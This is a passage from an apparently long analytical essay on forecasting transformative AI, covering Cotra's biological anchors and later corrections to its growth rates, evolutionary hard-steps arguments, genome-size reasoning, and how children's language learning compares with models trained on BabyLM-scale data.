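| Evolution | Training repeats the computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | The requirement is larger still | not estimated | 10% |

Cotra regarded the long-horizon anchor as a cautious default and gave an 80 percent chance that that much computation or less would be enough to train transformative AI. She could see someone defending a probability as low as one third. If none of the anchors was large enough, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

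### From FLOP to a year

The model assumes that a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and that this amount doubles every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to a limit of 1 percent of the largest national economy. Better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. The model caps the total improvement from algorithms at a factor ranging from 100 for the lifetime anchor to 100,000 for the evolution anchor.

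A rough calculation for 2050 shows where the median comes from. By then, FLOP per dollar would have doubled twelve times, to about 4 x 10^20. If the US economy grew by 3 percent a year from about $21 trillion in 2020, 1 percent of it would be about $500 billion, enough to buy 2 x 10^32 FLOP. Better algorithms would have cut the medium-horizon requirement to 3 x 10^31 FLOP, the lowest value the model allows for it. A developer could afford medium-horizon training and everything cheaper, but not long-horizon training, which would need at least 10^34 FLOP. The affordable anchors carry 65 percent of the weight, but each covers a wide range around its median, so the total probability is about half.

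Cotra's best guess was an 18 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50 percent by about 2050 and 80 percent by 2100. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her conservative and aggressive versions gave 2 percent and 45 percent for 2036. Readers who accepted the method could therefore still disagree widely about the chance by 2036.

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median to about 2040, mainly because she now thought a less capable system would be enough. She had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially in science. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of AI research, because the resulting systems could build the rest. For example, if people would need ten years to get from that point to an artificial scientist, AI researchers that made the field ten times faster would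 get there in one year.

This also made short horizons more plausible. A system could speed up AI research while learning inefficiently, as long as it worked on tasks similar to its training data. Cotra had seen little evidence that it had become easier to train a machine to learn as efficiently as a person, but she no longer thought the first transformative systems would need to. The ten-year shift therefore came from a change in her view of what such a system had to be able to do, without any new measurement of the brain.

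In 2023 Tom Davidson built the same feedback into a formal model. In it, AI systems take over a growing share of research tasks, which speeds up the development of chips and algorithms, and their success attracts more investment. This moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Davidson also expected about three years between AI that could do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them (*Davidson on takeoff speeds*).

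### What happened to the growth rates

Nobody can check the predicted date yet because transformative AI has not arrived, but the assumed growth rates are easier to check. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, by the writer Scott Alexander, does so using John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model. Cotra and Davidson had assumed that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year. Estimates from the research group Epoch AI put the actual growth at about 10.7-fold a year, combining 3.6-fold growth in physical compute (by coincidence, the same number) with a threefold gain from algorithms.

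The difference matters because the model has to cover such a long distance. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and the medium-horizon anchor is nearly twelve orders of magnitude higher, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The time to cross twelve orders of magnitude is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of yearly growth:

- At 3.6-fold a year, 12 / 0.556 = about 22 years, or 2042 if the count starts in 2020.
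- At 10.7-fold a year, 12 / 1.029 = about 12 years, or 2032.

Cotra's median was later than 2042 because she expected the early boom in spending to slow. Multiplied together, her assumptions for the years after 2025 give about 2.5-fold growth a year. At that rate, growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes 30 years.

Most of the error came from underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and chip prices, though they didn't account for training runs getting longer. But they assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30 percent a year, while Epoch estimated 200 percent. Using Epoch's figure instead raises total growth from 3.6-fold to 8.3-fold and cuts the 22 years to 13.

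Cotra had warned that this was the part of the model she had researched least. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 the best program needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate because many researchers had been working directly on that test, whereas nobody could yet work directly on reducing the compute needed to train a transformative system.

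Even without her adjustment, the study would have given a gain of only 1.7-fold a year. Alexander points to later research in which the apparent speed of progress varied tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Researchers had already made the easy improvements in simple image recognition, but had much more room to improve on the hardest tasks.

Crox got a date of about 2030 from Davidson's model by using Epoch's growth rates and lowering the compute requirement. The new growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from lowering the requirement from 10^36 to 2 x 10^32 FLOP, a figure based on his estimate that systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. He admitted that this estimate was hard to ground in data. Alexander presents the 2030 date as the effect of correcting the growth rates.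 Because the date also depends on the lower compute requirement, the claim that the original model was right apart from its growth rates is somewhat too generous.

### Where the models of 2026 stand

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train. Cotra had projected that a developer could afford about 4 x 10^26 FLOP for the largest run of 2025.

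Kaplan says that public estimates of this compute have typically been too high, and that most of the growth in capabilities in recent years has come from algorithmic progress. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. To go from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to 10^26 in six years, compute must grow about 3.2-fold a year, a little less than Epoch's 3.6-fold. Kaplan's statement covers only Anthropic's models, so it doesn't show how much compute other developers used.

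To compare a 2026 model with Cotra's anchors, we convert its compute into the amount needed for the same result with 2020 algorithms. At Epoch's estimate of a threefold gain a year, six years of progress multiply its 10^26 FLOP by 3^6, or 729, giving about 7 x 10^28 FLOP. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates a gain of about sixfold a year, which multiplies the 10^26 by 6^6, or about 47,000, giving about 5 x 10^30 FLOP.

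| Anchor | Median (FLOP) | At threefold yearly gains | At sixfold yearly gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 7 times above | 470 times above |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 140 times below | 2 times below |
| Genome | 3 x 10^33 | 41,000 times below | 640 times below |
| Medium horizon | 3 x 10^34 | 410,000 times below | 6,400 times below |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 1.4 billion times below | 21 million times below |
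| Evolution | 10^41 | 1.4 trillion times below | 21 billion times below |

By either estimate, a model that used close to 10^26 FLOP has passed the median of the lifetime anchor. The economy isn't growing at 30 percent a year, so the low weight Cotra gave this anchor looks reasonable. At sixfold gains, such a model is also within a factor of two of the short-horizon anchor, so that anchor is the next to be tested. The conversion is only approximate, because it assumes that efficiency gains measured on existing benchmarks apply equally to the abilities a transformative system would need.

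Alexander argues that events have already ruled out the short-horizon anchor. The research group METR measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. By February 2026, AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds and were approaching tasks that take a day, but they still weren't AGI.

But Cotra's horizon is the length of the training examples, not of the tasks a system can do afterwards. One reason she gave for taking this anchor seriously was that skills learnt over short horizons might carry over to longer ones. Much of a language model's training consists of predicting the next word, so language models' progress on tasks lasting hours is some evidence for short horizons.

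### Does the brain tell us anything about the machine?

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach, arguing that brains and AI programs use computation so differently that the amount one needs doesn't predict the amount the other needs. Alexander's earlier essay *Biological Anchors* (2022) illustrates this with the evolution anchor. On this argument, natural selection and laboratory research are such different ways of designing something that the computation used by one can't be used to estimate the computation needed by the other.

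Defenders of the model could reply that it already includes a term for better algorithms, which users can set as high as they like. Yudkowsky answered with a challenge to play Go at a professional level using only the methods of 2006 and 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. This should be possible if better algorithms had merely halved the computing power needed three or four times in the following decade. He thought some discoveries make a task possible for the first time, and that a steady rate of improvement can't represent them.

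Yudkowsky was closer on the rate of progress. At Epoch's figure of a threefold gain each year, a decade of progress amounts to a factor of about 59,000, not 16. The evidence so far favours Cotra on the larger claim. Alexander finds that no new paradigm had overturned the trends by early 2026, and that progress had mostly followed compute, as Cotra expected. Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would arrive before 2050 either way, because researchers would find a new method if the existing one was going to take that long. That reasoning holds up well, although the existing method turned out to be faster.

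A 2022 finding further supports his doubts about the anchors. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers could get the same performance with less compute by training smaller networks on more data. In Cotra's model, however, this pointed to a *later* date, because she had based the size of her network on the brain, and under the new rule a network of that size needed more data.

Several readers of her 2022 update objected that a cheaper way of training shouldn't delay a forecast. One suggested that the brain might be a poor guide to how large a network needs to be. An animal can't double its experience without living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast, so large brains may have evolved to make the most of scarce data. Developers with plenty of data could then reach human-level performance with a network much smaller than a brain. Another reader disagreed, arguing that a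 larger network learns faster from new experience, and that this is much of what we mean by intelligence.

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist objected instead that the model's complexity obscured its dependence on one or two assumptions, mainly Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing. If computing keeps getting cheaper indefinitely, developers will eventually be able to afford any anchor, including a rerun of evolution. Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, and that this one was still useful for calculating a date. But Nostalgebraist had also mentioned in passing that little research supported the forecast of algorithmic progress, which was the estimate that proved wrong. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly warned that the model was overconfident because it used single values for such quantities instead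 of ranges.

The biological inputs still affect the forecast, but less than these trends do. Alexander reports that keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast, because the extreme anchors cancel out. The estimate of the brain's speed has more influence. In Cotra's neural-network anchors, a system ten times as fast also has more parameters and needs more data, so training it takes about a hundred times as much compute. Carlsmith's mechanistic range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s therefore becomes a range of about eight orders of magnitude in training compute. That range changes the date by 14 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and by about 8 years at 10.7-fold.

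Karnofsky defended the model in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, arguing that most of Yudkowsky's criticism concerned assumptions Cotra had not made. In particular, she did not claim that developers would build transformative AI by brute-force training on the scale of the anchors. Karnofsky treats training on that scale as sufficient, but not necessarily required.

Such a bound gives no reason to doubt that AI will come earlier, but Karnofsky also used the model to set an upper limit on the probability of early arrival. In 2021 he wrote that he would have trouble understanding anyone who put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 above 50 percent. The faster growth in effective compute has weakened that limit, but not his argument about 2060 and 2100.

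### Models without the brain

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's model and GATE, a later economic model from Epoch, both kept Cotra's method of setting the compute requirement. Other forecasters replaced the biological estimates with measurements of AI systems. Epoch's Direct Approach, published in 2023, estimates how much training compute a language model would need for its writing to be indistinguishable from a person's over long passages. It bases the estimate on scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction errors shrink as its training compute grows. Human performance is still the standard, but the calculation doesn't require an estimate of how the brain achieves it.

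The AI Futures Model, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, goes further in the same direction by extrapolating METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, then modeling how automated research would speed up later progress. Its first major milestone is the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Three months after publishing the model, the AI Futures Project reported that its forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid 2028.

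These models avoid the uncertainty about neurons, but they require a different assumption about what counts as human level. A forecaster who extrapolates task lengths must decide how long a task an automated coder has to handle, and whether success on measured tasks carries over to real work. Sarma and colleagues find that forecasts from compute-based models now centre on the 2030s. They recommend that independent institutions test the models' assumptions and compare their predictions with outcomes, as climate scientists and economists do with their own models.

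## What evolution suggests about the difficulty of intelligence

Cotra's largest anchor, the computation of every animal brain since the first neurons, quantifies an older argument that engineers should be able to produce intelligence with no more searching than evolution did. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight and without aiming for it, whereas engineers can choose a goal, plan ahead and copy designs that already work. Moravec was making this argument by 1976, and the philosopher David Chalmers gave a version of it in 2010.

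In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two forms of the argument from evolution. In the first, engineers rerun evolution on computers by testing many programs, keeping the best and varying them, so the difficulty depends on how much computing power that takes. The second form is only the claim that intelligence can't be extremely hard for engineers to build, since evolution produced it without foresight. This form doesn't require an estimate of computing power, but it does require some confidence in the ability of AI researchers, for which evolution provides no evidence. Both forms assume that intelligence did not take extraordinary luck to evolve.

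### Adding up the brains

Cotra built the evolution anchor from three quantities. Nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, which she rounded to 10^16 seconds. For the number of animals alive at any moment she used 10^21, roughly today's population of nematodes, which are tiny worms. She assumed that each performs 10^4 FLOP/s, since the best-studied nematode has about 7,500 synapses. The total is:

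10^21 animals x 10^4 FLOP/s x 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Including larger brains hardly changes this. Seven billion human brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each total 7 x 10^24 FLOP/s, a little less than the worms' 10^25, and there were far fewer people for nearly all of the period.

Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives this anchor as 10^45 FLOP, ten thousand times the 10^41 that Cotra's forecast uses. Her derivation doesn't support the higher figure, which would require the world's animals to have averaged 10^29 FLOP/s.

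Other estimates are broadly compatible with Cotra's. Shulman and Bostrom instead counted neurons. They put the world's insects at about 10^24 neurons and multiplied by ten to allow for all other animals, giving 10^25 neurons alive at once. They calculated that simulating a billion years of these neurons in one year would require a computer running at 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron is. Over the roughly 3 x 10^7 seconds in a year, that comes to a total of 3 x 10^38 to 3 x 10^51 FLOP, although the inputs they list seem to give a low end about a thousand times higher. Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt reviewed Cotra's anchor in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* and offered an alternative of 1.79 x 10^40 FLOP, using Landauer's limit on how little energy computation can use.

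Engineers could probably manage with much less computation than any of these totals. Much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as immune systems, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. Cotra adds that animal populations were far larger than an efficient search would need, and that survival is a noisy test of intelligence. Training AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, took about 10^23 FLOP, equal to a hundredth of a second of evolution at 10^25 FLOP/s. If AI training were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals.

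The total could also be too low, because it covers only brains. The forum post *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that animals also need an environment to evolve in, and simulating one could take far more computation than storing text or running a simple video game. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a realistic copy of nature would be the best place to evolve intelligence, so they don't expect the environment to require a prohibitive amount of computation. Still, 10^41 FLOP is an upper bound only if an environment that takes little computation to simulate is good enough.

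### Why success on Earth proves so little

It is also an upper bound only if Earth was a typical planet. Suppose that intelligence evolves on just one in 10^1000 planets with life. Anyone who asks how hard it was to evolve would still live on a planet where it happened, as we do. This is an *observation selection effect*, meaning that we have the evidence only because the outcome was a success. If Earth was that lucky, engineers would have to simulate vast numbers of planets to evolve intelligence reliably.

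Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Every member of that group comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, whether such planets are common or rare, so we can't infer from our own evolution how hard it is for intelligence to evolve.

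Under the *self-indication assumption*, your existence is also evidence for theories on which more observers exist. If intelligence evolves easily, there should be about 10^1000 times as many planets with beings like us, so this rule multiplies the odds of easy evolution by the same factor. Shulman and Bostrom note that even if the biological evidence made hard evolution a trillion trillion times more likely, someone using this rule should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolution was not hard. They conclude that the rule strongly supports the evolutionary argument, but they accept that many people will object to settling a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. Those who object need to look for evidence that the selection effect could not have produced.

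### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Observers will always find that each step needed to produce them happened at least once among their own ancestors, but it need not have happened in other branches of life. *Convergent evolution*, in which lineages evolve the same ability independently, is therefore evidence that the ability is not very hard to evolve.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows and ravens, whose ancestors split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools and deceive each other to protect their food stores. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors split from ours about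 100 million years ago, also use tools and pass the mirror test of self-recognition.

So evolution got from a worm's nervous system to flexible learning several times on one planet. That counts strongly against theories that this was the hard step in evolving intelligence, but earlier or later steps may still have required luck. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, which may also have had some less obvious feature that made later brains possible. Eyes, for instance, evolved in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had.

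No other living species has reached human-level intelligence. This might mean that the last step is hard, or that the first species to take it prevents others from following. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) raise the possibility that several human-like species evolved this intelligence and that ours drove the rest to extinction. Forecasters also face the difficulty that a crow's brain might be as poor a starting point for general intelligence as a chess program is.

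### Hard steps and the age of the Earth

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of evolution that intelligence is rare. Intelligence took roughly half the Sun's ten-billion-year lifetime to appear on Earth, although nothing obvious connects biology to the life of a star. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, most planets never produce it, and the rare successes tend to come late. Carter thought it would be too much of a coincidence for the usual time to roughly match a star's lifetime, so he concluded that it is far longer.

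His explanation was that our history includes a few *hard steps*, each with an expected wait longer than the time available. The chance of completing n such steps by time t is proportional to t^n. The economist Robin Hanson compared this to people trying to pick five locks within an hour, when we hear only about those who succeed. Among those who succeed, locks that take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average will each have taken about a quarter of an hour. We therefore can't tell how hard a hard step was from how long it took.

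The timing of intelligence on Earth can limit estimates of how many hard steps its evolution required, because the time left after the last step should be about as long as the gaps between steps. If Earth is habitable for 5.6 billion years and intelligence appeared after 4.5 billion, 1.1 billion years are left, which fits about four steps. With seven steps, about a fifth of the planets that evolve intelligence in time, or (4.5/5.6)^7, would do so as early as Earth did. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step fits into the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. This is encouraging for AI developers because they must reproduce whatever makes human thought general, though they can skip earlier steps such as the origin of cells.

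Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, tested Carter's reasoning with dates for four transitions: the origins of life, of complex cells, of sexual reproduction, and of intelligence with language. Without assuming even the order of magnitude of each waiting time, they found that the expected waits probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. They listed what would overturn the result, including evidence that a transition happened more than once, or that something other than rare chance events caused the long delays.

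Mills and colleagues argued in Science Advances in February 2025 that some evolutionary steps may look unique only because the other examples died out. Scientists long thought that complex cells had acquired photosynthetic bacteria as permanent parts only once, over a billion years ago, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out early in Earth's history, we would probably not know they had existed. Mills and colleagues also argued that other steps may have happened once because the first lineage to succeed filled the niche or changed the planet.

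Mills and colleagues attribute the delays to a lack of oxygen. People need air with at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere did not reach that reliably until about 400 million years ago. On this account, human life was impossible for the first 91 percent of Earth's history, however easily intelligence evolves. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and the oxygen record can't explain the timing of the earliest steps. But their alternative removes Carter's main reason for believing in hard steps, which was that he could think of no other cause for such a long delay. It also means that four billion years is a poor measure of how much evolutionary search it took to produce intelligence.

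*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) defends a different version of the hard-steps idea. It argues that the transitions to the genetic code and to symbolic language were hard because each needed both a code and something able to interpret it. Neither is useful without the other, and both had to become stable together. This is a conjecture supported by game theory, and the paper doesn't measure how often such transitions fail. Even if the conjecture is right, it has limited consequences for AGI, because engineers don't need a genetic code and can train their systems on language that people have already produced.

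### How long is the recipe?

A separate argument is based on what evolution's search produced rather than how long it took. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each has four possible values and so holds two bits, which makes about 750 megabytes in total. Storing one byte for every synapse in an adult brain would take at least 100,000 times as much. The genome is therefore too small to list the brain's connections and can hold only rules for growing a brain that learns the rest. People who expect AGI soon often infer that those rules must be fairly simple.

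Cotra quantifies this idea with her genome anchor. She assumes a system that runs at 10^16 FLOP/s but has only 7.5 x 10^8 adjustable parameters, one for each byte of the genome. If each training example lasts about five years, which is in the middle of her range, her median estimate of 3 x 10^33 FLOP implies about two billion examples.

She doubted that anyone could build such a system soon, because it would perform millions of operations per parameter every second, while ordinary networks perform 1 to 100 per parameter each time they process an input. She also applied the idea to mice, whose genome is about as large as ours. Training a network with a mouse-sized genome to pick up new video games quickly should have cost a little over $2 million in 2020, but nobody had done it.

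Comparisons between species suggest that the human part of the recipe is even shorter. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues developed a way to count the cells in whole brains. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain has the mass and proportions expected of a primate brain with its number of neurons. It stands out for how many neurons it has. *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?* gives about 86 billion for people, 33 billion for gorillas and 28 billion for chimpanzees. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the human figure could be from 61 to 99 billion, which would give people 2.2 to 3.5 times as many neurons as chimpanzees.

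Small genetic changes might be enough to produce such a difference. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that slight shifts in gene regulation contributed to it by prolonging growth before birth. If people are clever mainly because they have a standard primate brain with about three times as many neurons, then human intelligence may come from enlarging a design that already works. AI developers make the same bet, that scale is enough, when they train larger versions of existing networks.

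Neuron counts don't establish this, though. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human total. All but about 6 billion of these (97.5 percent) are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The location of neurons clearly matters as well as their number. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* also notes that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30 percent of the human neocortex (most of the brain's outer layer) and 17 percent of a chimpanzee's. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, also have language, which may have needed genetic changes unrelated to brain size.

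### Short recipes can be hard to find

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador draws nearly the opposite lesson from the small genome. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. Animals learn so fast because they start life with highly structured brains. The wiring is too complex to list in the genome, so evolution had to compress it through what Zador calls a *genomic bottleneck*.

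*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* models evolution and learning as two nested loops. In the inner loop, an animal learns during its life, and in the outer loop, evolution adjusts the genome that sets up the next animal's brain. Because the genome is so small, it can encode only simple circuits that are useful in many places. On this view, the genome's 750 megabytes are the compressed result of hundreds of millions of years of testing, and a human childhood is only the last stage of training.

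Zador's reply exposes a real gap in the argument from genome size, which is that a short genome can still be hard to find. A ten-digit code is short, but someone who has to guess it faces ten billion possibilities. Evolution could build on partial successes instead of searching blindly, but we can't tell from the genome's length how many of those there were. Zador also expects the bottleneck to suggest ways of building networks that learn quickly, so his reply isn't wholly pessimistic. Finding out how much knowledge infants start with requires experiments on children.

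Evolution makes AGI look feasible and provides a very loose upper bound on the compute needed to build it. It doesn't provide a date, because nobody knows how much more efficiently engineers can search than natural selection did. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether avoiding natural selection's waste would reduce the compute needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, as Epoch estimated, the gap between 5 and 25 orders of magnitude equals about 36 years of growth.

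## What children's learning shows about data and inborn knowledge

A child learns to talk, reason and master new games from far less language than current AI systems need. *Sample efficiency* is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Some people think today's systems make up for poor sample efficiency with huge amounts of text, and that developers will run out of text or never find enough for many of the things people do. They therefore expect AGI to take a long time.

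### Words heard and tokens read

Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, including speech they overhear. The total by age 12 is 24 to 84 million words, which they round up to 100 million. Developers count training text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, a 2026 model, on more than 32 trillion tokens; The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives the figure as 33 trillion. At 1.3 tokens per word, the rate assumed in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), 33 trillion tokens are about 25 trillion words, or 250,000 times the child's 100 million.

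The ratio depends on the person. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the psychologist Michael Frank estimated that children hear up to about a million words a month in talkative surroundings and about a tenth of that where people don't talk to them much. A 20-year-old who reads two or three books a week may have taken in 400 million words.

| Person | Words heard or read | V4-Pro's words for each of these |
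|---|---|---|
| Child of 5 who hears little speech | 6 million | 4.2 million |
| Child of 5 who hears a lot of speech | 60 million | 420,000 |
| Child of 12, rounded up | 100 million | 250,000 |
| Well-read adult of 20 | 400 million | 63,000 |

The lowest counts of words children hear matter most to the argument, because even a child who has heard very little speech can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

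### Why the word counts mislead

Words are a small part of what a child takes in. By Moravec's figures for the retina, a four-year-old who has been awake half the time has received about 10^15 visual signals, roughly 40 times the number of tokens in V4-Pro's training. That count exaggerates the useful information, because what a child sees mostly stays the same from one moment to the next. Children who are blind from birth also learn to speak, so sight can't be the whole explanation.

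Children also touch and move things and see what happens. Adults simplify their speech for children and respond to what they say. A language model spends most of its training predicting text it had no part in producing, though developers later train it on people's reactions to its answers.

Children are also born with brains that evolution has set up to learn quickly. A neural network usually starts from random numbers, so its training has to provide some of what evolution gives a child, as well as what the child learns while growing up. It may be fairer to compare a child with a model that has already been trained and is learning something new.

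A model's training text also covers much more than any one person knows. DeepSeek's includes many languages, scientific papers and technical reports, so this breadth accounts for part of the 250,000-fold difference.

### Inborn models or general learning

*Nativists* attribute children's efficient learning to what children are born with. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke holds that infants have "core knowledge" of objects, agents and events. A learner who already divides the world into objects and agents has far fewer possibilities to consider when an adult points and says a new word. In 2017 the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and colleagues argued that machines that learn like people would need intuitive theories of physics and of other minds, and the ability to build causal models. They left open how much of this infants inherit and how much they learn very early. Gary Marcus, a psychologist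 and critic of deep learning, has gone further and urged developers to build such structure into their systems.

The linguist Noam Chomsky made a narrower claim about grammar, known as the *poverty of the stimulus* argument. He argued that the sentences a child hears fit infinitely many grammars, yet children reliably arrive at the right one, so they must be born with constraints specific to language. Someone could accept Spelke's view without accepting this one.

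*Empiricists* hold that general learning methods are enough if the data is rich. The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that language models refute nativism about grammar, because they learn grammar with few built-in constraints. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) replies that the models needed trillions of words, while children hear at most about ten million a year. To test the nativist claim, researchers have to limit a network to the experience a child could have.

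### One child's head camera

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, came closest to doing this. They used recordings from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video, about 1 percent of the child's waking hours, supplied 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

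Their network turns each frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training makes the two lists more similar when the frame and utterance occurred together, and less similar when they did not. The researchers did not build in strong assumptions about what words mean or which objects exist.

To test the network, the researchers gave it a word and had it pick the matching image from four. Guessing would score 25 percent. The network scored 61.6 percent on 22 words, using images from the child's own video. When the researchers trained it on shuffled data, in which utterances no longer matched frames, the score fell to 26.7 percent, which shows that the network had learnt from words and sights occurring together. CLIP, a similar network trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7 percent.

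The network did much worse on unfamiliar photographs of single objects against a white background, which resemble the pictures in laboratory tests of infants. It scored 34.7 percent on 64 words, while CLIP scored 99.4 percent. The network also linked "hand" with sand, because adults mostly said "hand" while the child was playing in sand.

These results weaken the claim that children need inborn constraints to start connecting words with objects. The study didn't test grammar or an understanding of causes, however, and the child's movements and attention helped the network by determining what the camera recorded. Training also repeated the same data many times. Lake, the study's senior author, told Scientific American that current models don't need as much input as they get to make meaningful generalisations, and the study supports this for first nouns in familiar surroundings.

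### Grammar from 100 million words

The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests what networks can learn from the amount of language a child hears. Entrants may train on 100 million words or, in a smaller category, on 10 million, which is about how many a child hears in the first two to five years. The main grammar test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. Individual people score close to 90 percent.

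Models trained on this little text do surprisingly well. On the competition's tests, the winners of the first round outperformed Llama 2, which was trained on trillions of words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews the best results and reports that GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, scored 81 percent on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and only 86 percent after training on 100 million.

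The models do much worse on the constructions that matter most to Chomsky's argument. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker must move the second "is" to the front. The simpler rule of moving the first "is" gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", a kind of mistake that children very rarely make. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) reports that networks trained on 8.5 million words of speech to children favored questions formed by word order, as in the simpler rule. Bazin and colleagues found that later models trained on under 100 million words did barely better than chance at forming questions.

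They conclude that these experiments neither refute the poverty of the stimulus argument nor prove that grammar is inborn. That seems right, because a failure by one kind of network doesn't show that every general learner would fail. They also found that networks trained on 4.3 million words of speech to children scored the same on the BLiMP grammar test as networks trained on that much Wikipedia, so simpler language doesn't seem to be what these networks lack.

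Adding pictures or a teacher hasn't closed the gap either. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a round with 32 models. In one category, a larger model could correct or score the learner's writing, but this was less effective than ordinary training on text. In the 100-million-word category, the winner on language tasks averaged 58.4, while the organisers' best version of GPT-BERT, the previous year's winning design, averaged 63.0. The pictures and corrections were poor substitutes for what a child sees and hears, so the result is weak evidence about the value of real social contact.

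For the 2026 round, BabyLM allowed pictures and teacher feedback in its main categories. The top English BLiMP score in the 100-million-word category on 6 May was 80.75 percent, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). GPT-BERT scored 86 percent, but the two scores aren't strictly comparable because GPT-BERT's designers chose their own mixture of text and could reuse it without limit, whereas entrants may now go through their data at most ten times.

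*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the category's best score so far on a test of basic world knowledge is 59.54, where guessing would score 50. A network trained on as many words as a child encounters evidently learns a good deal of grammar but very little about the world. Children must get most of that knowledge from their senses or from other people, or be born with it.

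### Children learn faster as they go

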